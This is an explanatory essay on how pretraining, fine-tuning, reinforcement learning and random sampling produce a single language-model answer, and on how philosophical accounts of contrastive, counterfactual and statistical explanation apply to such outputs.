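# Explaining individual AI model outputs from training objectives and general laws

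## How training leads to a single output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that have been given further training. When an assistant gives a wrong or strange answer, people often explain it by pointing to what its developers trained it to do. They may say that it produced likely text because it was trained to predict likely text, or that it agreed with the user because it learned to please human raters. Others cite a regularity that researchers have found across many such models. Either kind of statement might explain the particular answer, only a tendency to give answers of that kind, or not much at all. Which it explains depends partly on how machine learning works and partly on what counts as an explanation.

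An output is the text a model produces on one occasion in response to one prompt. A training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Several steps lie between the objective and an output, and an explanation can easily skip some of them.

### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total at every token position (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention components move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons rework the numbers at each position separately. The weights, which are the adjustable numbers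 inside the network, determine what these components compute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents models of two sizes, with roughly 7 billion and 32 billion weights, from first update to last.

The last step of the computation gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

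$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This example uses invented numbers and a vocabulary of only three tokens, Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, to keep the arithmetic short. Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a network early in training might assign a logit of 1 to Sydney, a common word in text about Australia, and 0 to each of the others. Softmax then gives Sydney a probability of 0.576 and the other two 0.212 each.

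### The loss and one gradient step

Pretraining, the longest stage of training, uses an enormous body of text with no labels. At each position the network receives the true preceding tokens and computes a probability for every token that might follow. The loss, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

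$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights together, $x_t$ for the actual token at position $t$, and $T$ for the number of tokens in the batch. A low probability for the actual token means a high loss, which is why Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, also calls the loss on a single token its surprisal. The formula has no term for truth, so a training document that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia pushes the model towards Sydney in the same way that a correct one pushes it towards Canberra.

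To lower the loss, the training software computes the gradient: one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all of these numbers in one backward sweep through the network. Each weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, \nabla L(w)$$

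The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Optimisers used in practice also rescale the gradient, but they are based on this rule.

Suppose the next training sentence is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The loss on its last token is $-\log 0.212$, or 1.55. The gradient of this loss with respect to a token's logit is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the one that came next. The gradient is −0.788 for Canberra, 0.576 for Sydney and 0.212 for Melbourne. If training could change the logits directly, at a learning rate of 1, they would become 0.788, 0.424 and −0.212. Canberra's probability would rise from 0.212 to 0.485, and the loss would fall to 0.72.

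Real training changes the logits only indirectly, by adjusting weights that also affect the logits for other prompts. Each adjustment is very small, and the learning rate of the smaller Olmo 3 model peaked at 0.0003. Training on a sentence about Canberra therefore also slightly changes how the model responds to sentences about other things, by amounts that nobody chose. Barez and colleagues refer to this when they write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

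Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the smaller model on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or close to 1.5 million updates. The larger model got 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, or a little under 700,000 updates. Weights can also change without a gradient step. After pretraining the larger model, the team trained it further in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, then merged the resulting weights into one model.

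Chance affects training from the start because the weights begin at random values. A random seed is the number that fixes those values and other chance elements of the run, such as the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports training language models of five sizes from ten seeds each and finds training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a researcher can give the Australia prompt to a series of them and see whether and when Canberra overtakes Sydney. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model with public weights from every major stage of training.

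### Later stages change the objective

After pretraining, a model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both patterns occur in documents. Developers therefore train it further, with different objectives. *SPT* (2026) lists the objective at each stage for a small model with 360 million weights: next-token prediction on blocks of text, then a chat loss that counts only the assistant's tokens, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

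Supervised fine-tuning, the stage with the chat loss, applies the formula above to prompts with suitable replies. For the version of the smaller Olmo 3 model that reasons at length before answering, the team used about 2.27 million examples and went through them twice. Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written much of the reasoning and many of the replies, so the next token in the training text was often one that another model had generated.

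Many developers then train on comparisons. A person or a model picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of that reply relative to the other. Ettinger and colleagues did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which computes a loss directly from each comparison.

Reinforcement learning uses no target text. Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, describe it as learning through experience instead of by copying training data. The model generates its own answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more probable. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum or runs some code, or another model trained to imitate human ratings. The objective is the expected reward over the answers the model samples. Some developers add a penalty to this objective for moving away from the behaviour of the model they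 started with.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives the settings of one such run, without that penalty. Each update used 256 prompts with 16 sampled answers apiece, and training raised or lowered an answer's probability depending on how its reward compared with the average of the other fifteen. If 4 of the 16 succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each success is 0.8 above the average of the others and becomes more probable, while each failure is about 0.27 below and becomes less probable. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The team kept only prompts on which some answers succeeded and some failed.

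An answer with malformed markers around its reasoning received zero reward, whatever its content. The team ran the same training procedure from two different checkpoints, with the same prompts, order and seed. In one run 0.34 per cent of answers were malformed, and in the other 0.03 per cent. The reward was the same in both, so the roughly tenfold difference comes from what the two models had learned beforehand, though this is a single pair of runs.

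These late stages can involve very few updates. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model went through 750 updates of reinforcement learning, compared with nearly 700,000 in pretraining, and the team later extended the run to 2,300. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, its score rose from 34.4 before reinforcement learning to 47.6 after 750 updates and 68.1 after 2,300. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares replies, preference tuning had raised the score from 69.1 to 78.6, but it fell to 74.2 and then back to 69.1 over the same reinforcement learning run. One stage can evidently undo the gains of another. The "training objective" of a deployed model is therefore a sequence of objectives, all of which shape its weights.

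### The draw

The model's weights stay fixed when a user types a question, but the input text varies and usually includes more than the user can see. Developers place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's words, and the model's probabilities depend on all of this text. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model is 1,700 words long.

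Suppose after all its training the model assigns logits of 2, 1 and −1 to the three candidates for the Australia prompt. Softmax converts these logits to the probabilities in the middle column below.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.705 | 0.879 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.259 | 0.119 |
| Melbourne | −1 | 0.035 | 0.002 |

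Temperature is the number that the software divides every logit by before applying softmax. Values below 1 widen the differences between logits, which makes the leading token more probable, and values above 1 narrow them. The log-odds of two tokens, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, equal the difference between their logits after this division. For Canberra against Sydney, the log-odds are 1 at temperature 1 and 2 at temperature 0.5.

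Software could take the most probable token every time, a method called greedy decoding. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this produces generic and repetitive text, so in practice the software usually draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. The three probabilities can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with Canberra covering the stretch up to 0.705, Sydney the stretch from there to about 0.965, and Melbourne the rest. If the computer picks the random number 0.83, the output is "Sydney". At temperature 0.5, Canberra's stretch reaches 0.879, so the same number would give "Canberra".

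Other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Ettinger and colleagues tested their reasoning models at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, meaning that the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95 and discards the others. In the invented example, this rules out Melbourne. Random sampling can still affect the score on a whole test. Across three runs of each of 14 models, scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 on MMLU, a much larger test.

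After drawing a token, the software adds it to the text and repeats the computation. In pretraining, the network always received the true preceding tokens, but now it works from whatever it has produced so far. A remark about the harbour is therefore more probable after "Sydney" than after "Canberra", and a single early draw can change the content of a whole paragraph. The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before.

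### Where an explanation could attach

The user asked the model for the capital of Australia, and it answered Sydney. At least six explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

- One could cite the objective: pretraining raised the probability of whatever word tends to come next, and Sydney is a likely word in a sentence about Australia.
- One could cite the data. Perhaps much of the training text set Sydney beside phrases like this one, and some of it got the capital wrong. Particular examples can also look like obvious candidates. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 included 290 identity prompts, and anyone asking why the model gives its name as Olmo would probably look there first.
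- Someone who has studied the checkpoints might point to the updates, which at some stage raised Sydney on prompts of this kind and never brought it down far enough. Biderman and colleagues, in a position paper of 2026 that Trott quotes, would rather begin here. They grant that it is useful to know why a model did one thing on one input, but regard it as more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour.
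- The internal computation offers another reply: on this prompt, certain components of the network pushed Sydney's logit up to 1 and held Canberra's down to 2.
- The prompt may have mattered, in the user's wording or in instructions the user never saw. Had the question mentioned Parliament House, the logits would probably have been different.
- And there is the draw. The random number was 0.83. Anything below 0.705 would have produced "Canberra", from the same weights and the same prompt.

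## What is being explained: a sampled answer, a probability or a tendency

The six explanations of "Sydney" conflict less than they seem to, because "Why did the model give that answer?" can mean several different questions. One is why the model answered Sydney this time, when it usually answers Canberra to the same prompt. Another is why Sydney had a probability of 0.259 on this prompt, regardless of which answer was sampled. A third is why the model tends to name the largest city, since it also gives Istanbul as the capital of Turkey and Toronto as the capital of Canada. Someone who has seen the same mistake in several companies' models might ask why models trained in this way tend to make it.

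An explanation that answers one of these people's questions may not answer another's. The random number 0.83 explains why the software drew Sydney and not Canberra, but not why Sydney had a probability of one quarter. Sydney may have had that probability because the training text often set it beside "Australia", but that would not explain Istanbul. If the wider tendency comes from a faulty geography quiz in the fine-tuning data, the quiz explains why this model makes the mistake, but not why models that never trained on the quiz make it too. Conversely, nearly all language models learn by next-token prediction, so that shared objective cannot by itself explain why one of them answers Sydney and another Canberra, or why two training runs that differ only in their seed disagree.

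Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of networks, mostly don't try to explain a single draw. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take explanations to be about how a network generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new inputs. They treat the network as a deterministic function. On this view, randomness enters only after the network has finished computing, so even a complete explanation of the network would leave open which city the software drew.

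### Why this rather than that

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that the question the words express depends on context. Part of that context is a contrast, the alternative the speaker has in mind.

The explanation of an event can depend on what the event is contrasted with. In an example that the philosopher Peter Lipton discusses in *Making a Difference*, a drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. If other countries suffered the same drought, it does not explain why the famine struck India rather than them, though the Indian government's failure to stock enough food might. Lipton proposes that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second.

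Under this rule, the cause of the model's answer depends on what the answer is contrasted with. If the same prompt produced Canberra a minute earlier, the weights and text were the same both times, and only the random number differed. If the model almost always answers Canberra when the question mentions Parliament House, the cause is the wording. If another company's model almost always answers Canberra to the identical text at the same sampling settings, the cause must be a difference in how the two companies built and trained their models.

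A cause can favour an outcome without explaining why it happened rather than a particular alternative. Lipton discusses why the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not also invite him. Similarly, if thousands of training documents put Sydney after "Australia" but just as many put Canberra there, the Sydney documents do not explain why the model answered Sydney rather than Canberra.

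More detail does not necessarily make an explanation more useful. Lipton imagines someone whose car is belching black smoke and who receives a complete derivation of the smoke from laws and conditions. Many of the causes it lists also make the car run, so the owner still does not know what to fix. A full record of the arithmetic behind one output would have the same fault, since the same weights also produced the logit for Canberra.

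Lipton's rule is easiest to apply when there are two actual cases to compare. He admits that it is harder to apply to a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, because the fall never happened. The same difficulty arises in explaining why a model answered "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" to one prompt on one occasion. But the software also computed a probability for "Canberra", which we can measure.

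### Log-odds

Suppose someone asks a model whether to repot an orchid this week, and wants a one-word answer. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, with 0.1 left over for everything else. When the user adds that the orchid is in flower, the figures become 0.3 and 0.6. The log-odds of No against Yes have risen from −0.69 to 0.69:

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.3} - \log\frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.69 - (-0.69) = 1.39$$

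A shift of 1.39 means that the extra sentence multiplied the odds by four.

Now suppose the user leaves out the flower and asks for a reply in French. "Oui" gets 0.58, "Non" 0.29, "Yes" 0.02 and "No" 0.01. The probability of "Yes" falls much further than it did with the flower, but the log-odds of "No" against "Yes" are still −0.69. The request for French explains why the model answered "Oui" rather than "Yes", but not why the answer was favourable. Someone who tracked only the probability of "Yes" would conclude that the French request was a more important cause than the flower, even if they wanted to explain why the answer was favourable.

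Philosophers have proposed tests for contrastive explanation that match two different readings of the log-odds. Christopher Hitchcock counts a factor as relevant to "why E rather than A" if it changes the probability of E given that one of the two occurs, which happens exactly when it shifts the log-odds. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, objects that the cited causes must also make E more probable than A, so the log-odds must end up above zero. On his view, the contents of an urn with 20 per cent green balls and 80 per cent red explain why a randomly drawn ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red.

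By Sober's test, the weights and the prompt explain why the model answered Sydney (probability 0.259) rather than Melbourne (0.035), but not why it answered Sydney rather than Canberra (0.705). Together with the random number used in sampling, they give Sydney a probability of 1, and so explain why the model answered Sydney rather than any alternative.

The two tests give different results when a cause makes an answer more likely but still less likely than the alternative. Suppose a remark about the Opera House moved the log-odds of Sydney against Canberra from −3 to −1. The remark passes Hitchcock's test and fails Sober's. It seems fair to say that the remark explains the rise in the mistake's probability, but that the mistake itself still has to be explained by the draw.

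### Holding the draw fixed

A computer usually gets its random numbers from a generator whose internal state determines what comes next, so a developer who recorded that state could repeat a draw exactly. This suggests we can make the question more precise by asking what the model would have answered to a different prompt with the same random numbers.

Running the new prompt does not show what the model would have answered in the original run, because each run makes a new random draw. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe the difference using Judea Pearl's levels of causal reasoning. Changing something and sampling again is an intervention, and it shows how often each answer follows from the change. A counterfactual concerns the particular answer the model already gave, and it reuses the random draws that produced that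 answer.

To carry them over, one needs an exact account of how the draw works. The Gumbel-max trick supplies one. The software adds a separate random number $u_i$ to each token's logit $z_i$ and outputs the token with the largest total:

$$x = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ comes independently from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below $u$ is $e^{-e^{-u}}$. This noise reproduces softmax exactly. For token $i$ to win with a total of $x$, the total of every other token $j$ must fall below $x$, which has probability $e^{-e^{z_j - x}}$. Multiplying these probabilities by the density of token $i$'s own total, and integrating over all values of $x$, gives

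$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_i - x} \exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In the Australia example, the logits were 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and −1 for Melbourne. Suppose the noise was −0.4, 1.1 and 0.3. The totals are then 1.6, 2.1 and −0.7, so the output is Sydney. Suppose also that mentioning Parliament House would have raised Canberra's logit to 3 and left the others unchanged. With the same noise, Canberra's total would have been 2.6, and the model would have answered Canberra. Sydney's noise was 1.5 higher than Canberra's, so any change that raised Canberra's logit lead over Sydney from 1 to more than 1.5 would have been enough.

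If nobody recorded the noise, one can still infer its likely values from the fact that the model answered Sydney. The counterfactual answer is then Sydney with probability 0.45 and Canberra with probability 0.55. A fresh sample on the new prompt would be Sydney with probability only 0.12. The counterfactual probability of Sydney is higher because the original answer is evidence that Sydney's noise value was high.

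### Experiments with the same noise

Two groups applied this to real models at about the same time. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) stored the state of the random number generator at every token, so that they could change one word of an answer and regenerate the rest with the same noise. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, for a short story about a captain. In the story, Captain Lyra finds treasure on the Golden Isle, watches the island fade away and ends up alone. They then renamed her Maeve. The story diverged after a few tokens with fresh noise, but with the same noise the next sentence was identical, and only later does the plot change, when Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. Changing the ship's name or replacing "sea" with "blue" also altered the plot, while deleting "trusty" changed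 only the closing words.

In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues replaced a random token in answers to 2,000 questions, once in the first half of the answer and once in the second. In both models they tried, the regenerated text stayed closer to the original when they reused the original sampling noise than when they used fresh noise.

They also had Llama invent census records. The fictional men and women had the same median income, so comparing the medians showed no effect of sex. An effect did appear in the individual records when the team changed a person's sex and held the noise fixed. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose.

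Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model and kept the prompt the same. They took sentences that a model had already written, inferred the sampling noise behind them, and reused that noise to generate text from an altered version of the model. One alteration was an edit to GPT2-XL, an older model, meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They first tested it on prompts from Wikipedia, which mostly have nothing to do with the Louvre, so a perfectly targeted edit should have left the text unchanged. The edit distance between the old and new text was about 10 to 15 per cent, and this kind of edit was the most precise method they tested. They also tried 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the counterfactual versions mentioned Rome, and 45.4 per cent still mentioned Paris. The edit had changed the model's tendency, but many individual sentences would still have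 mentioned Paris.

### Other noise fits the same probabilities

A serious objection to all of this is that many combinations of noise and selection rule produce the same probabilities on every prompt but imply different things about what the model would have answered on a given occasion. Sampling cannot tell these combinations apart. One of the alternatives, inverse transform sampling, lays the probabilities end to end on a line and picks a point. The table covers a case in which the model answered Sydney, nobody recorded the noise, and Canberra's logit then rises from 2 to 3.

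| Method | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw on the new prompt | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| Same Gumbel noise | 0.452 | 0.548 | 0 |
| Same point on a line ordered Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0 |
| Same point on a line ordered Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra | 0.452 | 0.487 | 0.061 |

The last row looks wrong because mentioning Parliament House sometimes changes the answer from Sydney to Melbourne, even though it cuts the probabilities of both cities by the same factor. This happens only because Melbourne is next to Sydney on the line.

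Gumbel noise avoids such results because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the answer can switch only to a token whose probability grew by a larger factor than that of the original answer. Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If the software drew A and a change raises A's probability to 0.7, the answer must still be A.

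But stability does not single out Gumbel noise, because later work found other stable mechanisms. Ravfogel and colleagues reply with a theorem based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which each option has a fixed strength plus random noise and the largest total wins. In that model, the noise must be Gumbel if there are more than two options, the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, and the resulting probabilities match softmax. The theorem rules out other noise under those conditions, but a sampler need not work like Thurstone's model, and Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice an appeal to precedent.

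The objection seems to me to leave two defensible positions.

One can find out which sampler the software uses and accept the answer it gives, even if that makes the numbering of the vocabulary part of the explanation. Or one can claim only what the probabilities support, which in this example is that Sydney would have remained the answer after the change with a probability between 0 and 0.45. The experimental findings may depend less on the choice of sampler than the individual answers do. When Chatzi and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama with inverse transform sampling, the text still stayed closer to the original than with fresh noise, though not as close as with Gumbel noise.

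*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) raises a different difficulty. Holding Gumbel noise fixed always favours the token that the model actually produced, even when that token's meaning has changed. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, and someone asks what it would have answered had the options been in another order. The fixed noise still favours the letter B, whichever option it now labels.

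### A one-in-a-thousand answer

Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.999 and Perth 0.001. If a million people send the same prompt, about a thousand of them get Perth. One of them asks why, but their prompt was identical to the ones that produced Canberra. In the Gumbel form, Perth's noise exceeded Canberra's by more than 6.9, the log-odds of Canberra over Perth, which happens in about one in a thousand draws. Philosophers disagree about whether citing such a small chance explains the answer at all.

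The weights, the training data and the prompt all bear on why Perth had one chance in a thousand rather than one in a billion. A developer who wants fewer such mistakes needs to know why Perth had that probability, and can learn little from the draw. The screenshot alone does not show that the answer was rare. A hundred more samples would contain about fifty Perths if its probability were 0.5, but most likely none if it were 0.001.

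The exact wording of almost every long answer is improbable, so a low probability alone doesn't show that something odd happened. If an answer runs to 100 tokens and each had a probability of 0.9, that exact wording had a probability of about one in 38,000. To ask a useful question about a long answer, people have to group the possible answers by what matters to them, such as whether the answer recommends an operation or advises against it.

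### An early token that settles the rest

Suppose a user asks a model whether to accept a job abroad. The model's first token is "Yes" with probability 0.55 and "No" with probability 0.45. The probability that the full answer recommends the job is 0.95 after "Yes" and 0.03 after "No". Before the first token is drawn, that probability is 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.03, or 0.536, which gives log-odds of 0.14. Drawing "Yes" raises the log-odds to 2.94. Six paragraphs of reasons follow, each quite predictable from the text before it.

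The earlier paragraphs are a good explanation of why the sixth paragraph praises the salary, but not of why the model recommended the job rather than advising against it. If the first draw had gone the other way, the model would probably have written six paragraphs of reasons against the job.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that real answers contain tokens like this, where swapping one probable token for another significantly changes the outcome. The proposed test samples many continuations and compares the distributions of their outcomes. The paper predicts that most swaps would change only the wording. Forks in unexpected places might suggest that the model was not planning its final answer before it began to write.

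Small changes can also add up without any single point where the text sharply diverges. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute much of the drift in their counterfactual sentences to slight differences in word choice that accumulate as the text goes on. Captain Maeve's happy ending may have come about this way. With the noise behind that story held fixed, her name made the difference between a sad ending and a happy one, but that doesn't mean the name Maeve makes happy endings more common. To find out, one would have to generate many stories under each name and count the happy endings, and the two counts might well be the same.

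## Explaining a single case by a general law

Someone might tell the user who got Perth that the model names the wrong capital about once in a thousand tries. This reply uses a general fact to account for one event. So does "it was trained to predict the next token", if the speaker is assuming some generalisation about how networks with that training behave. Philosophers call this covering-law explanation, which derives an event, or its probability, from a general law and the particular conditions. Later philosophers have mostly argued about the version Carl Hempel gave in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965).

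### Laws without exceptions

Hempel starts with something the philosopher John Dewey noticed while washing dishes. Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds and set them upside down on a wet plate. Soap bubbles grew out from under the rims, then shrank back. The hot glass had warmed the air trapped inside, which expanded and then contracted as both cooled. Given the gas laws and the facts about the glasses, the bubbles had to behave this way.

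Hempel calls this a deductive-nomological explanation, "nomological" meaning that it relies on laws. The premises must be true and must logically imply the event, and at least one must be a law without which the event would no longer follow. In the Australia example, someone who recorded the sampling noise could explain "Sydney" like this:

1. Law: the software outputs the token whose logit plus noise is largest.
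2. Law: given the text "The capital of Australia is", a network with these weights computes logits of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and −1 for Melbourne.
3. Condition: the software ran this network on that text at temperature 1.
4. Condition: the noise was −0.4 for Canberra, 1.1 for Sydney and 0.3 for Melbourne.
5. Therefore, the output was "Sydney".

Line 2 concerns only one network, but it passes a test for laws that Hempel, who had no satisfactory definition of a law, borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Under this test, a law must support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The gas law implies that the oxygen in a cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure. "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" might be true, but it doesn't imply that anyone else would have been bald if he had joined. Line 2 passes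 because the network would have computed the same logits whenever anyone sent it that text. "Every answer the model gave last Tuesday was under 300 words" fails because a request for an essay might have produced a longer one.

### Laws that hold most of the time

People who explain an output rarely know the logits or the noise, but they may know how often the model responds in a certain way. Hempel's inductive-statistical model is meant for explanations based on this kind of knowledge. His example is a patient, John Jones, who recovered from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Penicillin doesn't cure every such infection, so nobody can deduce that Jones would recover, but the drug made his recovery very likely.

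Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of prompts that ask for the lethal dose of a medicine, and call these prompts of kind A. The explanation of one refusal would be:

1. Statistical law: the probability that the model refuses a prompt of kind A is 0.95.
2. Condition: this prompt was of kind A.
3. The model refused this prompt (lines 1 and 2 support this with probability 0.95).

Hempel requires this probability to be fairly close to 1, though he thinks any exact minimum, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. He wants an explanation to show that the event was to be expected. A fair coin's probability of one half therefore can't explain why a particular toss came up heads, but it can explain why 10,000 tosses produced between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because that result had a probability above 0.95.

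Hempel points out that premises can make each of several events probable but all of them together very improbable. If each token of a long answer was probable given the tokens before it, the inductive-statistical model arguably applies to each token but not to the whole text, because that exact wording was very improbable.

Hempel also describes deductive-statistical explanation, which derives one statistical regularity from others. We can deduce from the softmax formula that halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of Canberra against Sydney. This explains a change in the model's tendency without referring to any single output.

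### Two rates for one refusal

Now suppose the operator's system prompt, which the user can't see, instructs the model to answer clinical questions in full (feature B). The model refuses only 5 per cent of prompts that have both A and B, but it refused this one.

The argument above still has true premises. But another argument, based on the 5 per cent rate, looks equally sound and gives a probability of 0.95 that the model would answer. If the model had answered, someone could have used that argument to explain why, so an explanation was available whatever the model did. Hempel calls this the ambiguity of inductive-statistical explanation. It can't arise in the deductive case, because true premises never imply both that something happened and that it didn't.

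If a model refuses 95 per cent of prompts of kind A but only 5 per cent of those with B, then B must be rare among A prompts. If the model refuses every A prompt without B, about 5.3 per cent of A prompts have B. If the operator's product became popular and half of A prompts had B, the overall refusal rate would fall to 52.5 per cent with no change to the model. The 95 per cent figure therefore depends partly on which prompts people send.

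Hempel's solution is the requirement of maximal specificity. Let $K$ be the set of statements that people accept at the time, and suppose an explanation cites the probability $r$ of an outcome $G$ in a class of cases $F$. If $K$ and the premises together place the case in a narrower class $F_1$, they must also imply that the probability is the same there:

$$p(G \mid F_1) = p(G \mid F) = r$$

Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity makes an exception for probabilities that follow from mathematics alone. Without it, every statistical explanation of a refusal would be disqualified, because the probability of refusal is trivially 1 in the class "prompts of kind A that the model refused". He reworded the requirement in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968) to fix a defect that another philosopher had noticed.

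Anyone who knows about the system prompt must therefore use the 5 per cent rate. But 0.05 is far from 1, so for that person the refusal has no inductive-statistical explanation. The user, who doesn't know about the system prompt, can still accept the explanation from the 95 per cent rate. Hempel grants that whether a statistical explanation is acceptable depends on what people know.

### Rerunning the computation

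The class has to be narrow enough to reflect any known fact that bears on the outcome. Hempel considers a sample of radon, a radioactive gas that loses half its atoms every 3.82 days. Temperature, pressure and the age of the sample don't affect the rate of decay, so the explanation can leave them out. If someone had measured the sample an hour before the end of the period and found more radon left than expected, the explanation would have to include that measurement.

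For a language model, one can fix the weights, the sampling settings and every input token. The user's name and the day of the week then matter only if they appear in the text, since the network receives nothing else. The refusal rate for this exact input might seem to satisfy the requirement.

However, specifying the state of the random number generator can narrow the class further, and the probability of refusal is then either 0 or 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that experiments on neural networks are perfectly reproducible, but the outputs of a commercial service may not be, because rounding errors can vary with how its servers group requests. Hempel also counts everything that follows logically from $K$ as part of $K$. By that standard, someone who has the weights, the input and the generator's state "knows" the output before running the model, and can't accept an explanation that gives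 it a probability of 0.95.

That person can have a deductive-nomological explanation. Inductive-statistical explanations are for people who lack some of this information, including almost everyone who uses a commercial model. But as with Lipton's smoking car, the full deduction doesn't identify what a developer should change. It would help more to know that the model refuses 5 per cent of prompts with B and nearly all prompts without it.

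### Improbable answers

The output "Perth" had a probability of 0.001, so on Hempel's account it has no statistical explanation. But if a million people send the prompt, the probability that between 900 and 1,100 of them get "Perth" is above 0.99. Hempel's account can therefore explain why about a thousand people got "Perth", but not why any particular one of them did.

D. H. Mellor also argued, in 1976, that high probability matters. He held that an outcome isn't well explained if its probability is below one half, and that raising a probability matters only because it helps to make it high. On this view, a remark about the Opera House that raised the probability of "Sydney" from 0.05 to 0.259 still wouldn't explain the answer well.

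Richard Jeffrey argued the opposite in 1969. If a process is really a matter of chance, he thought, we understand its improbable results as well as its probable ones, because the same process produces both. Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out, also drops the requirement of high probability. To explain an outcome, Salmon lists the factors that change its probability and says which of them applied. If one A prompt in twenty has B, the explanation of the refusal is:

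1. The model refuses 95 per cent of prompts of kind A.
2. It refuses 5 per cent of those with B and 99.7 per cent of those without, and no other fact would change either figure.
3. This prompt had B.

This counts as an explanation even though B made the refusal less likely. The same three lines would have explained an answer if the model had given one. Salmon accepted this consequence but acknowledged that many people would find it unintuitive.

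Peter Railton keeps Hempel's laws and deduction but uses them to derive the event's probability instead of the event. His example is a uranium nucleus that emits an alpha particle. A law gives the probability of this during an interval of length $\tau$ as $1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay constant, provided that no outside radiation interferes. The full explanation also derives the law from quantum physics and ends by stating that the nucleus did in fact decay. An explanation of Perth in this form would be:

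1. Theory: the weights, softmax and the sampling method together determine how probable each token is.
2. Law: given this text, the network outputs "Perth" with probability 0.001.
3. Condition: the software ran the network on this text.
4. Therefore, "Perth" had a probability of 0.001.
5. Addendum: the output was "Perth".

Line 5 doesn't follow from the others, and Railton doesn't claim it does. He thinks we have explained a chance event once we have described the process that gave it its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that theories like quantum mechanics explain only probabilities, not individual outcomes. On that view, Railton's explanation of Perth ends at line 4, and line 5 just reports what happened.

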